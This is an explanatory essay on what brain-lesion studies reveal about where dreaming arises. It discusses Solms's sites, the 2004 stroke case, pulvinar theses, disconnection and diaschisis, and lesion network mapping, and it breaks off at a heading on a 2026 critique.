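Nineteenth-century doctors described two kinds of dream loss. In 1883 the French neurologist Jean-Martin Charcot reported a patient who still dreamed in words but no longer saw any images in dreams. A few years later Hermann Wilbrand described a woman who had stopped dreaming altogether. Later writers merged the two cases into a single Charcot-Wilbrand syndrome.

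Solms again separated the loss of dream images from the complete loss of dreaming. He attributed the first to damage in the occipital lobes, often on both sides, and the second to damage in the inferior parietal lobule, an area on the lower outer surface of the parietal lobe that combines information from several senses. The original cases could not settle the matter. Nobody examined Charcot's patient after death. Wilbrand found damage where his patient's temporal and occipital lobes meet, but Hattingh notes that Wilbrand did not report whether he had looked at the rest of the brain.

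However, the PET studies had found that the inferior parietal lobule was less active during REM sleep, when most dreams occur. This is puzzling if dreaming requires that region.

The two findings are compatible, because a region can be necessary for dreaming without being more active than usual during dreams. The parietal lobe helps a waking person move around and attend to real objects. During REM sleep, it could be much less active overall and still make a small contribution that dreaming requires.

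Alternatively, Solms may have picked the wrong part of a larger area of damage. Yu (2001) explored this possibility in *Neuroanatomical correlates of dreaming* by re-analysing the scans and case reports using Brodmann areas, a standard numbering of regions of the cortex. According to Hattingh's summary, only one of 61 cases from before Solms's study had a lesion confined to area 40, the part of the inferior parietal lobule at the centre of the dispute. The most common site, the region where the temporal and occipital lobes meet, was damaged in only 16.4 per cent of cases.

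In Solms's own series, 60 per cent of the cases involved area 40. The same proportion involved area 22, in the neighbouring temporal lobe. Yu then looked at 21 patients with damage in area 40 and counted where else they had damage:

| Other damaged region | Patients out of 21 |
|---|---|
| Area 22 (upper temporal lobe) | 16 (76%) |
| Area 37 (between the temporal and occipital lobes) | 10 (48%) |
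| Thalamus | 8 (38%) |
| Area 19 (occipital lobe) | 5 (24%) |

PET had shown low activity in the inferior parietal lobule during REM sleep but no change in areas 19, 22 and 37. Yu therefore attributed the loss of dreaming to the temporo-occipital region, a few centimetres further back than the site proposed earlier.

Yu was right that Solms's patients could not isolate the parietal lobe, but his reasons for choosing the alternative were weak. He used activity evidence to choose between regions that the same injuries had damaged, and a region whose activity stays the same in REM sleep may have nothing to do with dreams. The same reasoning would favour area 22 at least as strongly, because it also showed no change on PET and more of the 21 patients had damage there than in area 37. The 61 earlier cases were not a fair sample either, because doctors had published most of them as studies of people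 who could no longer recognise what they saw, a problem that tends to follow damage near the occipital lobe.

The overlap figures also cover only people who had stopped dreaming. Determining whether dreaming depends on area 37 requires knowing how many people with damage there still dream.

### The patient of 2004

Bischof and Bassetti's case linked dreaming to yet another site. Their patient's stroke had damaged the inner surfaces of both occipital lobes, including the right lingual gyrus, an area involved in recognising faces and landmarks. She temporarily lost part of her vision. According to Bower, she continued to have vivid dreams for three days after the stroke and told her doctors on the fourth that they had stopped.

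Bischof and Bassetti recorded her sleep on the fifth day, and again three, four and six weeks after the stroke. She went through the normal stages, including REM sleep, but reported no dreams even when they woke her from it. A year later she was dreaming again, but her dreams were dull and came no more than once a week.

In Solms's scheme, damage in this position should have removed only the pictures from her dreams, but she stopped dreaming altogether. Bischof and Bassetti suggested that damage to the inner occipital lobes on both sides might be the minimum that produces the full Charcot-Wilbrand syndrome.

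Journalists reported this suggestion about how much damage stops dreams as a claim about where dreams come from. Live Science's *Where Dreams Are Made, Really* quoted the sleep researcher Jerome Siegel as saying the results confirmed that dreaming originates in a region separate from the brainstem.

This claim for a single dream region was based on a lesion. Nobody had compared the woman's brain activity during dreams with her activity during dreamless sleep, and the sleep recordings showed only that her sleep was normal. People leave this case out when they say that researchers first used scanners to identify a single spot and that later work found something more complicated.

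The timing also counts against the idea that the stroke destroyed a dream generator. Tissue at the core of a stroke usually dies within hours, yet she went on dreaming for three days. Dead tissue does not grow back, so other tissue must have produced the dreams she had a year later. Swelling around the injury or a slow change in some connected region might explain the delay.

Even the location was less clear than the headlines suggested. On the patient's scan, Hattingh found a second area of damage, in the thalamus, that the case report had mentioned only in passing. A case published in 2006 did not settle the question. A 24-year-old man had stopped dreaming after a bleed on the left side alone, where the temporal and occipital lobes meet, and his doctors concluded that damage on one side could be enough. But he had bled from a malformed blood vessel, and such malformations can starve the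 surrounding tissue of blood, so the damage may have extended well beyond the visible injury.

Hattingh also examined four people who still dreamed after strokes in the same artery as the 2004 patient's. Three had damage to the inner occipital lobe or the neighbouring temporo-occipital region, and at least two of these had damage only on the left. People can therefore still dream after some occipital damage, but these cases cannot test whether they can after losing the region on both sides.

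### Why an injury can mislead

A stroke damages the tissue that the blocked artery supplied. The middle cerebral artery supplies the outer side of the brain, including most of the regions in Yu's overlap table, which is why so many patients had damage in several of them. The posterior cerebral artery supplies the inner occipital lobe, as well as parts of the temporal and parietal lobes, the hippocampus and the thalamus.

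Suppose that dreaming depends on region B and not at all on its neighbour A, and that everyone with damage to B stops dreaming. The probability of dream loss after damage to A is then

$$P(\text{loss}\mid A\text{ damaged}) = P(B\text{ damaged}\mid A\text{ damaged})$$

Suppose damage to region B stops dreaming and damage to region A does not. If eight in ten of the strokes that hit A also hit B, eight in ten patients with damage to A will stop dreaming. A researcher who looks only at A will find a strong link and may wrongly conclude that dreaming depends on it. A larger sample of the same strokes will only make that conclusion look more certain. Researchers can distinguish the roles of the two regions by studying the few patients with damage to only one of them.

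The evidence also depends on when doctors question patients. Hattingh reports that people who stop dreaming after damage at the back of the brain often recover quickly. In the first weeks, swelling and other temporary disturbances can stop undamaged tissue from working. The same patient may therefore count as evidence that dreaming needs a region in week one and as evidence against it a year later.

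Patients may also continue to dream and lose only the ability to remember or report their dreams. Impaired language could explain the missing reports, because most people rely on the left side of the brain for speech and most published cases of dream loss involve damage on that side. To test this, Dumont and colleagues collected 31 cases of complete dream loss from the literature. They accepted only people with confirmed damage on one side and without epilepsy, since an epileptic area may be overactive. The damage was on the left in 22 cases and on the right in nine.

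However, many of the left-sided patients also had aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage. Among patients without aphasia, left-sided and right-sided damage were equally common. Dumont and colleagues suggest that people normally store a dream partly in words, and that those who can no longer do so may forget that they dreamed.

Aphasia cannot be the whole explanation. Solms found that only 52 per cent of the non-dreamers in the literature had it, and some people with aphasia dream, occasionally with their speech restored in the dream. But the figures undermine the view that the left hemisphere generates dreams. Dreaming does not seem to need the right hemisphere either, because a few people continued to dream after surgeons had removed almost all of it. These cases are a puzzle for lesion studies, because other people stop dreaming after a smaller injury on that side.

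General memory loss is a limited explanation for the absence of dream reports. In 1984 Italian researchers asked 52 patients with damage on one side of the brain, and 18 people without brain damage, about their dreams an hour after waking. More of the brain-damaged patients recalled nothing, but memory tests did not distinguish those who remembered dreams from those who did not. The same group then questioned 53 patients on ten consecutive mornings and found that people with damage towards the back of the brain were more likely to report no dreams. Unlike Yu's overlap figures, these group studies included people with brain damage who still dreamed, for comparison. They support a role for the back of the brain but do not identify a specific region.

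Even if a lesion removed exactly one region, the patient never recovered, and the reports were accurate, Richard Gregory's objection about a radio that howls when a part is removed, which he had made by 1961, would still apply. An engineer with a circuit diagram can work back from the howl to what the missing part did. Without a diagram, we know only how the remaining parts behave in its absence.

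In an interview for Web of Stories, Gregory said he had first raised the problem at an early meeting on what became artificial intelligence. He accepted that different parts of the brain do different things, and thought very broad localisations were correct. Applied to dreaming, his objection is that the remaining brain produces the patient's dreamless sleep. Dreams could stop because the lost region produced the images, or because it kept some other region from disrupting them.

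### Later patients

In 2013 Smaranda Leu-Semenescu and colleagues studied dreams in 13 people with auto-activation deficit, who had damage to brain structures involved in motivation. These patients could sit idle for hours, and when asked what they were thinking, they often said their minds were blank. With prompting, many could still do arithmetic or recall memories. The researchers found that such people could dream, which should not happen if dreams need a spontaneous drive from the forebrain.

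The *South China Morning Post* headline "Researchers conclude that dreams originate in the brainstem" does not follow from the fact that dreams survived damage to motivational structures, because most of the patients' forebrain was still there. According to the article, a full dream might also need the higher cortex. The patients' dreams are harder to reconcile with Solms's idea that the brain's motivational system drives dreams, but they count against his frontal site only if the injuries had disabled it.

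In *Dreaming with hippocampal damage*, Spanò, Pizzamiglio and colleagues (2020) examined the hippocampus, which lies outside both of Solms's sites. They recorded the sleep of ten healthy men and four men who had lost hippocampal tissue on both sides, with no detectable damage elsewhere. They woke each man about seven times on average during one night, three minutes into a period of REM or non-REM sleep, and asked what had been going through his mind.

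The patients described a dream after 23 per cent of awakenings on average, and the healthy men after 67 per cent. The patients' dreams also had much less content. One patient reported no dreams after any of his five awakenings and typically said that he could not picture anything.

Spanò and colleagues argue that these men, all of whom had amnesia, did not simply forget their dreams. Both groups said equally often, after about one awakening in eight, that they had dreamed but could not recall the content. The patients could also hold information for several minutes while awake. But a man who had completely forgotten a dream before he spoke would have reported no dream, so forgetting remains possible. Alternatively, the hippocampus may help to construct the scenes of dreams, or people who remember little of their days may have less to dream about.

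Three of the four patients dreamed, so people can dream with a damaged hippocampus. The results don't show whether people can dream without a hippocampus, because the men had lost only between 11 and 48 per cent of its volume on each side. The one who reported no dreams had lost less than a fifth.

Mark Blagrove and colleagues gave a questionnaire to 52 patients at a head trauma clinic. According to DreamsID's *Severity of brain injury is related to cessation of dream recall* (2025), 34.6 per cent said that they did not dream, compared with 34.9 per cent in Solms's series and 6 to 7 per cent of the general population. Patients who reported no dreams had more severe injuries, as measured by their level of consciousness and by how long their memory was disturbed after the injury. Scores on neuropsychological tests did not predict dream loss.

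The link between severity and dream loss makes it harder to locate dreaming by studying such patients. Severe injuries usually damage more of the brain, so damage to almost any region will tend to accompany dream loss unless researchers compare people with equally severe injuries. The link could also arise because dreaming depends on many regions, or because a badly injured brain is worse at remembering dreams. Blagrove and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell from their data whether patients failed to produce dreams or failed to store and recall them.

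A more selective study would need many people with similar small lesions, half of whom had stopped dreaming. In *Exploring the biological function of dreaming* (2025), Fischmann, Peters and colleagues tried to recruit such a group in Berlin. They planned to compare 35 dreamers with 35 non-dreamers, all with strokes in the posterior cerebral artery, partly to test whether dreams protect sleep. Between 2019 and 2024 they screened 255 patients and enrolled 14. Six completed the study, and only one was a confirmed non-dreamer.

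Of the patients the study lost, 84 did not meet the entry criteria, often because of dementia or old age. Others could not take the physical strain, declined to take part or had moved out of reach. Those who finished were on average nine years younger than the rest and had milder strokes. If severity matters as much as Blagrove's results suggest, even a larger version of the study might therefore have missed the patients most likely to stop dreaming.

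The one confirmed non-dreamer also complicates the first row of Solms's table. Fischmann and colleagues describe the structure of his sleep as intact, but only 9.2 per cent of it was REM sleep, compared with 16 to 27 per cent for the five dreamers. One case is weak evidence, but a patient who still has REM sleep after an injury may have less of it than normal.

Fischmann and colleagues concluded that these strokes may be a poor model of dream loss. They proposed briefly disturbing the parieto-occipital area in healthy volunteers with magnetic or electrical stimulation. Researchers could choose the site without regard to the arteries and compare the same person's dreams with and without the disturbance.

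## Destroyed tissue and cut connections in the brain

A patient can lose a function even though all the tissue that performs it is alive. If one region has to pass its output to another, damage to the fibres between them can stop the function. Neurologists call this a disconnection. Lesions in the same place can destroy tissue that performs the function in one patient and mostly connecting fibres in another, so the location of the damage does not show which has happened.

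### A man who could write but not read

The American neurologist Norman Geschwind revived the idea of disconnection in 1965 with his paper *Disconnexion syndromes in animals and man*. One of his main examples was a patient whom the French neurologist Jules Dejerine had described in 1892. After a stroke, the man spoke normally and could still write, but he could no longer read, even what he had just written. He could name a letter if he traced it with his finger.

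Dejerine examined the brain after the man died. An old stroke had damaged the visual areas of the left hemisphere and the rear end of the corpus callosum, the thick bundle of fibres that joins the two hemispheres. Geschwind's explanation runs as follows:

1. With the left visual areas out of action, the man saw only with his right hemisphere.
2. His knowledge of written words depended on the left angular gyrus, in the parietal lobe. The stroke had spared it, so he could write.
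3. To read, he had to get visual information from the right hemisphere to the left angular gyrus. It normally crosses at the rear of the corpus callosum, where the stroke had cut the route.
4. Tracing a letter helped because information about the movement reached the left hemisphere another way.

After the first stroke the man could no longer read, but he could still write, which shows that his knowledge of letters had survived. This counts against placing reading in the tissue that the stroke destroyed, as a doctor who knew only about his reading might have done. If he had also lost the ability to write, destruction of the angular gyrus would have been the better explanation. A second stroke, shortly before he died, did damage his left angular gyrus, and he could no longer write.

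### Effects at a distance

An injury can also stop undamaged tissue from working. In the early twentieth century, the neurologist Constantin von Monakow used the word diaschisis for cases in which a region far from the injury stops functioning because it has lost its usual input. For example, after a stroke in one cerebral hemisphere, PET scans often show reduced activity in the opposite half of the cerebellum, which the stroke did not damage.

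In a pure disconnection, the separated parts still work. Dejerine's patient, for example, still used his angular gyrus whenever he wrote. In diaschisis, the distant region works badly or not at all, so the patient may lose everything that depends on it. Some of these losses fade as the region adjusts.

Fibres of passage run through or just beneath a region on their way between two other places. A surgeon who removes the region also cuts these fibres, and may then credit the region with a function that depended on them.

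| What the injury did | Evidence that would support this explanation |
|---|---|
| Destroyed the cells that carry out the function | The function stops when only those cells die |
| Disconnected two working parts | Each part still does its other jobs |
| Silenced a distant region (diaschisis) | Undamaged tissue shows low activity, and the function returns if activity does |
| Cut fibres of passage | The function survives when the local cells die and the fibres do not |

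### Dreaming after leucotomy

Frontal leucotomy cut white matter in both frontal lobes and left most of the frontal cortex in place. White matter consists largely of nerve fibres, so the operation was closer to a deliberate disconnection than any stroke is. Many patients stopped dreaming. Solms estimated from the published series that 70 to 90 per cent lost dreaming completely or almost completely.

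These figures are weaker evidence than they look. The patients were seriously ill before the operation, and surgical methods and questions about dreams differed between series. Nobody had described REM sleep in the 1940s, so doctors could not wake patients from it and relied on what patients told them. Leucotomy also reduced initiative, so patients may not have tried to recall their dreams or bothered to mention them.

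*Virtual reality and consciousness inference in dreaming* suggests that researchers may have to wake patients with brain lesions during sleep to rule out that they still dream but can't recall it. Jus and colleagues did this in 1973 with lobotomized patients who had chronic schizophrenia, and collected few dream reports even from REM sleep. Waking people gives them less time to forget a dream, but it cannot rule out that they never stored the dream in memory.

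The operation also damaged tissue beyond the cut. *Localized cortical chronic traumatic encephalopathy pathology after single, severe axonal injury* describes the brains of five leucotomised patients who died at an average age of 78. Most of the damage to the white matter was at the site of the cut, where it was severe in all five. Further forward, the white matter was intact in one patient and had sparse to moderate scarring in the others. There was very little scarring behind the cut. As the title indicates, the cortex was also diseased in places, which may have caused some of the losses seen in leucotomised patients.

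If a disconnection did stop their dreams, it is still unclear which parts it separated. According to *Sleep and dreaming are for important matters*, the frontal lesions that stop dreaming typically interrupt dopamine fibres from the ventral tegmental area. These fibres run to the nucleus accumbens (a deep structure involved in reward), the amygdala, the hippocampus, the anterior cingulate and several areas of frontal cortex. Dreaming might need dopamine in one or more of these places. The operation fits Solms's proposal, in *Dreaming and REM sleep are controlled by different brain mechanisms*, that all dreams depend on this pathway. But it also cut other fibres, so its effect on dreaming does not prove that the loss of dopamine was responsible.

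People with damage to the outer surface of the frontal lobes generally report no change in their dreams, which makes it less likely that any frontal injury would stop dreaming. Damage to the inner and lower frontal cortex is harder to rule out as the cause, because this area is nearer the usual site of the cut. Patients who lost that cortex but kept the fibres beneath it would be a better test. The cortical damage would be the likelier cause if they stopped dreaming, and the damage to the fibres would be likelier if they still dreamed.

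Research on healthy people provides weak support for a role of white matter in dreaming. Vallat, Eichenlaub and colleagues (2018), in *Dream Recall Frequency Is Associated With Medial Prefrontal Cortex White-Matter Density*, compared 46 people who recalled dreams on about six days a week with 46 who recalled them on roughly one day in three weeks. The frequent recallers had denser white matter in the medial prefrontal cortex. The groups did not differ significantly in the other regions examined, including the hippocampus, the amygdala and the junction of the temporal and parietal lobes. The finding concerns recall rather than dreaming itself, and white-matter density on a scan does not show how well the fibres carry signals.

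### The pulvinar and the parietal lobe

The best-known attempt to explain dream loss after damage to the back of the brain by an effect on a distant region involves the pulvinar, the rear part of the thalamus, which has strong connections with the parietal lobe. Hattingh set out to confirm that damage to the inner occipital lobes could cause dream loss, and studied seven people with strokes in the posterior cerebral artery, three of whom had stopped dreaming. A neuroanatomist traced each lesion without knowing which patients dreamed.

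All three non-dreamers had damage to the pulvinar, and none of the four dreamers had any damage to the thalamus. The thalamic damage that Hattingh noticed on the 2004 patient's scan was also in the pulvinar, and it extended into the fibres that run from there to the cortex.

Hattingh concluded that pulvinar damage had disturbed the parietal lobe. Solms, who supervised the thesis, had already linked that lobe to complete dream loss. The thesis cites a patient who could neither read nor write after a bleed in the left pulvinar, a combination usually seen after damage to the left angular gyrus. If pulvinar damage can disable reading and writing by disturbing a distant region, perhaps it can stop dreaming in the same way. This explanation is closer to diaschisis than to Geschwind's kind of disconnection, because on Hattingh's account the parietal lobe itself had stopped working properly.

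Hattingh did not measure parietal activity, so this step remains an inference. Low activity in the undamaged parietal lobes of non-dreamers, but not of dreamers, would have supported it. Normal parietal activity would have favoured the rival view that the pulvinar itself contributes to dreams. That view has some independent appeal because Yang and colleagues found that the thalamus was connected with several sensory networks at once during REM sleep.

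An earlier thesis from the same group makes the result look much less secure. Marchbank (2013), also supervised by Solms, described three non-dreamers and six dreamers in *Posterior Cerebral Artery (PCA) Infarcts and Dreaming*. Ages, dates and symptoms suggest that Hattingh's three non-dreamers were the same three women, and that Hattingh's four dreamers were among Marchbank's six.

One of the three was a 56-year-old woman with long-standing hearing loss. According to Marchbank, her stroke in October 2012 damaged the left inner occipital lobe and the right parietal lobe, with no visible damage to the thalamus. She reported no dreams in the sleep laboratory in early November. On 20 November, another stroke damaged her right thalamus. About two months after the first stroke, she said she had been dreaming again for two weeks.

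If she is Hattingh's third patient, as seems very likely, she stopped dreaming before the stroke that damaged her thalamus and started again after it. Hattingh describes a right pulvinar lesion and no occipital damage, which would fit a scan from the later stroke. Marchbank suggests that poor blood flow might already have been affecting the back of her brain, and points out that the parietal lesion lay in the area that the rear of the thalamus projects to. That could explain why she stopped dreaming, but it is much harder to explain why her dreams returned after she had also lost part of the thalamus.

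Marchbank also reports a 54-year-old man who still dreamed after damage to the left thalamus. The thesis does not specify whether the damage included the pulvinar. The man does not seem to be among Hattingh's four dreamers, perhaps because Hattingh excluded people with damage outside the artery's territory.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on these two people. Suppose that pulvinar damage has nothing to do with dreaming. There are 35 ways to choose which three of seven patients have it, and only one way picks exactly the three non-dreamers:

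$$P = \frac{1}{\binom{7}{3}} = \frac{1}{35} \approx 0.03$$

The same calculation for Marchbank's nine patients gives a different picture:

| Feature | Non-dreamers | Dreamers | Probability of a match at least this close by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulvinar damage (Hattingh) | 3 of 3 | 0 of 4 | 1/35 (3%) |
| Thalamic damage (Marchbank) | 2 of 3 | 1 of 6 | 19/84 (23%) |
| Damage on both sides of the brain (Marchbank) | 3 of 3 | 0 of 6 | 1/84 (1%) |

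In Marchbank's account, damage to both sides of the brain separates the groups better than damage to the thalamus does. Neither thesis reports a statistical test. The small probabilities overstate the evidence because both researchers compared many features and reported the ones that differed. With so few patients, some feature will often separate the groups by chance.

Reduced blood supply is another possible explanation. Marchbank reports that two of the three non-dreamers had a narrowed basilar artery, which feeds the posterior cerebral arteries on both sides. Tissue that looks intact on a scan may have been getting too little blood to work normally. One of the two was the woman who had gone more than four years without a dream. A month after her nights in the laboratory, she described seeing her aunt's face, though she did not count it as a dream because nothing happened in it. Marchbank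 took this as a possible sign of recovery.

Mohana's smaller thesis from the group, *Cessation of Dreaming with Posterior Cortical Lesions*, analysed five patients and found damage to the thalamus and to both sides of the occipito-temporal region in the non-dreamers. It adds little independent support because the patients came from a larger project at the same university, probably Marchbank's. Mohana also reproduces a more useful table from Yu's re-analysis of Solms's cases. Only ten of the 35 people who had stopped dreaming after damage at the back of the brain had damage to the thalamus, so people can stop dreaming without it. This fits Hattingh's view that direct damage to the parietal lobe would also stop dreams, but it fits several other views equally well.

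The two main theses reached nearly opposite conclusions. Hattingh thought the results upheld Solms's distinction between parietal damage, which ends dreaming, and occipital damage, which removes only the visual images from dreams. Marchbank thought the distinction would have to be abandoned unless further evidence showed that all the patients who stopped dreaming after occipital damage also had thalamic or parietal damage. Marchbank's caution seems better founded. The patients who still dreamed show that dreaming can continue after occipital damage on one side, but the cases in these theses don't allow us to separate the effect of pulvinar damage from that of occipital damage on both sides.

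### Killing cells and sparing fibres

Unlike a stroke, a toxin injected in an animal experiment can kill the nerve cells in an area while largely sparing the fibres that pass through it. Toxins such as ibotenic acid act on receptors on the cells and overstimulate them until they die. Surgical removal by suction destroys both the cells and the fibres.

Studies of the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, show that results can depend heavily on how the tissue is destroyed. Monkeys whose orbitofrontal cortex had been surgically removed were slow to change their choices when the experimenter switched the reward from one object to another, and they showed less fear of snakes. Neuroscientists concluded that the region supported flexible behaviour and the control of emotion. In *Prefrontal mechanisms of behavioral flexibility, emotion regulation and value updating*, Rudebeck and colleagues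 (2013) repeated the tests on macaques after killing the region's cells with a toxin. These animals adapted normally to switched rewards and were as afraid of snakes as other monkeys.

To find out whether the surgery had cut passing fibres, Rudebeck and colleagues then removed only a narrow strip at the back of the region. This reproduced the difficulty with switched rewards, although it left most of the orbitofrontal cortex in place. If the toxin had also caused it, damage to the region's own cells would have been the better explanation.

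The toxin did disrupt a different ability. A monkey that has just eaten its fill of one food normally avoids objects that hide that food and chooses objects that hide a different one. Macaques without orbitofrontal cells were worse at this. The experiment therefore ruled out two functions that researchers had credited to the region and strengthened the evidence for another.

The same method would be less conclusive for the pulvinar. The fibres that carry its signals to the parietal lobe belong to its own cells, so a toxin that kills the cells also stops those signals. If dreams stopped, the cause could be either the loss of the pulvinar's own function or reduced activity in the parietal lobe. To separate these causes, an experimenter would have to interrupt only the fibres to the parietal lobe, leaving the pulvinar's cells and other connections intact. If dreams continued, the pulvinar's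 contribution would have to reach the rest of the brain by another route.

### Crossed lesions

Most brain regions come in pairs, one in each hemisphere. To test whether two regions have to work together, experimenters destroy region A on the left and region B on the right. The animal keeps one working copy of each, but in opposite hemispheres. If a function then fails, it probably depends on communication between the two regions.

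As a control, experimenters can destroy A and B on the same side, which removes about as much tissue but leaves an intact pair in the other hemisphere. If the animals with same-side damage did just as badly, the amount of tissue lost would explain the result and there would be no reason to infer a disconnection.

*Control of response selection by reinforcer value requires interaction of amygdala and orbital prefrontal cortex* (Baxter et al., 2000) reports a crossed-lesion experiment in rhesus monkeys. The researchers damaged the amygdala in one hemisphere and the orbital prefrontal cortex in the other. They also cut the main fiber bundles between the hemispheres, because signals could otherwise have crossed from the surviving amygdala to the surviving cortex. The monkeys still worked for food and had normal food preferences, but they did not change their choices after eating their fill of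 one food. Normal changes in choice would have suggested that the two regions can contribute without direct contact.

The result does not identify the route between the regions, because signals might pass through a third area. The experimenters also damaged the prefrontal cortex surgically, so they may have cut fibres passing through it. This is less of a worry for this task, because killing the orbitofrontal cells alone had a similar effect in the later toxin study.

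The woman in Marchbank's thesis who stopped dreaming and later resumed had damage to the left occipital and right parietal areas, something like an accidental crossed lesion. If dreaming needs these two areas to cooperate within one hemisphere, this damage could explain why she stopped. But nothing suggests that she had lost the connections between her hemispheres, and there was no patient with both areas damaged on the same side for comparison.

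### Stimulating white matter during surgery

Surgeons sometimes keep a patient awake while they remove a brain tumour. They apply a weak electric current to small areas while the patient speaks or does simple tasks, so they can avoid removing tissue the patient needs. The current disturbs a pathway for only a few seconds, which leaves no time for the slow recovery that makes strokes hard to interpret.

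Herbet and colleagues (2014) report one such patient in *Disrupting posterior cingulate connectivity disconnects consciousness from the external environment*. When the surgeon stimulated white matter beneath the left posterior cingulate cortex, the man stopped responding. Each time he came round, he said he had been in a dream, outside the operating room. The posterior cingulate lies within the hot zone that Siclari and colleagues associated with dreaming.

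Herbet and colleagues concluded that people need the region's connections to stay aware of their surroundings. The timing supports a role for the pathway, because the man stopped responding when the current was applied and responded again when it stopped. The evidence would have favoured the cortex itself if stimulating the white matter had had no effect and stimulating the cortex above it had produced the same dreamlike state.

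However, electrical stimulation can make fibres fire and send abnormal signals to distant regions, as well as temporarily cutting a connection. The dreamlike state could therefore come from a lost connection or from activity that the current set off elsewhere. The evidence also comes from only one man, who had a brain tumour and was awake at the start of each test. His case shows that disturbing this white matter can produce something like a dream, but it is not evidence that ordinary dreams stop when this tissue is lost.

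### Neglect after strokes beneath the cortex

Researchers have compared these explanations most thoroughly in people with spatial neglect, who fail to notice things on one side, most often after damage to the right hemisphere. Many have damage to the cortex, but some have strokes only in the basal ganglia or the thalamus, deep beneath it. These structures might themselves help to direct attention. Alternatively, the stroke might cut nearby fibres that connect cortical areas, or it might leave the cortex without enough input.

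A deep stroke may also leave the cortex short of blood. In 2002 Hillis and colleagues reported that people with neglect or aphasia soon after a deep stroke had reduced blood flow in cortex that looked undamaged on ordinary scans. When doctors restored the flow, the symptoms improved. In diaschisis, by contrast, the tissue has enough blood but works poorly because it has lost input. If the symptoms had persisted after blood flow returned, damage to the deep structures or their fibres would have been a better explanation.

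*Spatial neglect after subcortical stroke* (2025) examined patients with recent strokes in the right basal ganglia or right thalamus. The researchers laid each lesion over maps of fibre tracts from healthy people to estimate which connections the stroke had cut. They also used lesion network mapping, a method now in dispute, to estimate which distant regions have activity that normally correlates with that of the damaged area. The study found an association between neglect and damage to pathways linking areas of the cortex after basal ganglia strokes, but not after thalamic strokes.

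For the basal ganglia, the results favour fibres of passage. If neglect had depended on how much of the basal ganglia a patient had lost rather than on which tracts the stroke had cut, the basal ganglia themselves would have been the stronger candidate. The thalamic result is harder to use, because a study of a small group can easily miss a real effect, and a map of healthy brains cannot show whether a particular patient's fibres still work. Even so, it means researchers cannot assume that a thalamic stroke causes symptoms by cutting links between cortical areas. To test Hattingh's explanation of dream loss, they would need to scan the patients' own fibres, blood flow and parietal activity while the dreams were still missing, and again if the dreams returned.

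## What "distributed" means, and how a network map can mislead

Many researchers describe dreaming as a distributed function, meaning it depends on several parts, because damage at several sites can stop it. But parts can share work in different ways, and each would produce a different pattern of loss after damage.

### Four kinds of distributed function

In a chain, each part needs the output of the one before it, so breaking any link stops the function. Dejerine's patient, for example, could not read because a stroke had cut the route between two areas that reading depends on.

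When any one of several parallel routes is enough to support a function, losing one has little effect, and the function stops only when all of them are gone. An experimenter who damages the routes one at a time may therefore wrongly conclude that none of them is involved.

A code spread over many units has no critical part, because each unit contributes a little and the loss grows with the number removed. The psychologist Karl Lashley proposed something like this in 1929, after training rats to run mazes and removing different amounts of their cortex. Rats that lost more cortex made more errors, and the position of the damage seemed to matter little. Lashley called this mass action. Another possible explanation is that a rat can find its way by sight, touch or smell, and a larger wound is likely to impair more of these senses. Having several senses that work in parallel can look like mass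 action when an experimenter averages over many animals.

When parts interact, damage to one changes how the others behave, so adding up the separate losses doesn't predict the combined effect. In 1966 James Sprague removed the visual cortex on one side of cats' brains, and the cats stopped responding to objects on the opposite side. When he then damaged the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure, on the other side of the brain, the cats partly regained these responses.

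| Arrangement | One part lost | Several parts lost |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | The function stops | No further loss |
| Parallel routes | Little change | The function stops once every route is gone |
| Code spread over many units | A slight loss | The loss grows with the amount removed |
| Interacting parts | Depends on how the others adjust | Can be worse or better than the separate losses suggest |

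The differences can be large. Suppose that a function depends on three parts and that an injury destroys each with probability 0.2, independently of the others. The probability that the function stops is

$$P_{\text{chain}} = 1-(1-0.2)^3 \approx 0.49, \qquad P_{\text{parallel}} = 0.2^3 = 0.008$$

About half of patients would lose a function that works as a chain, and fewer than one in a hundred would lose one with parallel routes. If the three parts shared a code equally, patients would lose a fifth of the function on average. If the parts interact, the loss can't be calculated without knowing how they affect one another.

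Methods for analysing lesions often assume one of these arrangements. *Functional and structural lesion network mapping in neurological and psychiatric disorders* describes a method that assumes damage anywhere in a symptom's network can cause the symptom, as in a chain. *Critical‐Network Lesion‐Symptom Mapping* introduces a method for finding a set of regions in which performance falls in proportion to the damage, which is closer to a spread code.

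### Which kind fits dreaming

Solms's two sites look like links in a chain, because damage to either the back of the brain or the frontal white matter seemed to be enough to stop dreams. But a simple chain doesn't explain why a few people still dreamed after surgeons had removed almost all of the right hemisphere, or why only the people with damage on both sides had stopped dreaming in Marchbank's small group. The two hemispheres may therefore provide parallel routes for part of the process. They can't be fully interchangeable, since Dumont and colleagues found 31 people who had stopped dreaming after damage to one side alone.

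Blagrove and colleagues found more dream loss after more severe head injuries. This is weaker evidence for a spread code than it first appears, because mass action and a chain both predict that trend across a group. In a chain, a larger injury is more likely to break a link. In the three-part example, doubling the chance of destroying each part from 0.2 to 0.4 raises the chance of losing the function from 49 to 78 per cent, although every patient either keeps all of it or loses all of it. Researchers cannot distinguish a spread code from a chain by asking only whether people still dream. They would need to measure how much individual patients dream after different amounts of damage. The men with hippocampal damage reported fewer and poorer dreams, which hints at a graded loss, but there were only four of them.

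The evidence for interaction is more direct. The woman in the 2004 case lost her dreams only some days after her stroke and later regained them, so the surviving tissue must have changed. The evidence probably best fits a chain with partial back-ups, in which the surviving parts also adjust to damage, though nobody has tested that description directly.

### How lesion network mapping works

Since 2015, researchers have had a popular method for finding a network behind scattered injuries. It grew out of a real problem. *The return of the lesion for localization and therapy* points out that people can develop amnesia after damage outside the hippocampus, and parkinsonism on one side of the body after damage outside the pathway usually held responsible. If the injuries in such cases do not overlap, perhaps they all connect to the same network. The method, called lesion network mapping, looks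 for it as follows:

1. Researchers trace each patient's lesion and transfer its outline to a standard brain.
2. They take fMRI recordings of about 1,000 healthy people at rest. In each healthy person, they average the signal across the area that the patient has lost and correlate it with the signal everywhere else in the brain.
3. They combine the results from the healthy people into one connectivity map per lesion, and often keep only the strongest correlations.
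4. They average these maps across patients, or mark the places to which most of the lesions connect. Some studies require at least 75 per cent.

In a variant, researchers correlate the connectivity maps with patients' symptom scores instead of averaging them.

The only patient data the standard method uses are the location of the damage and, in some studies, the severity of symptoms. Everything else comes from correlated activity in healthy brains, and two regions can have correlated activity without being directly connected. So although the method starts from lesions, it relies on activity evidence to link a lesion to a network.

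### The critique of January 2026

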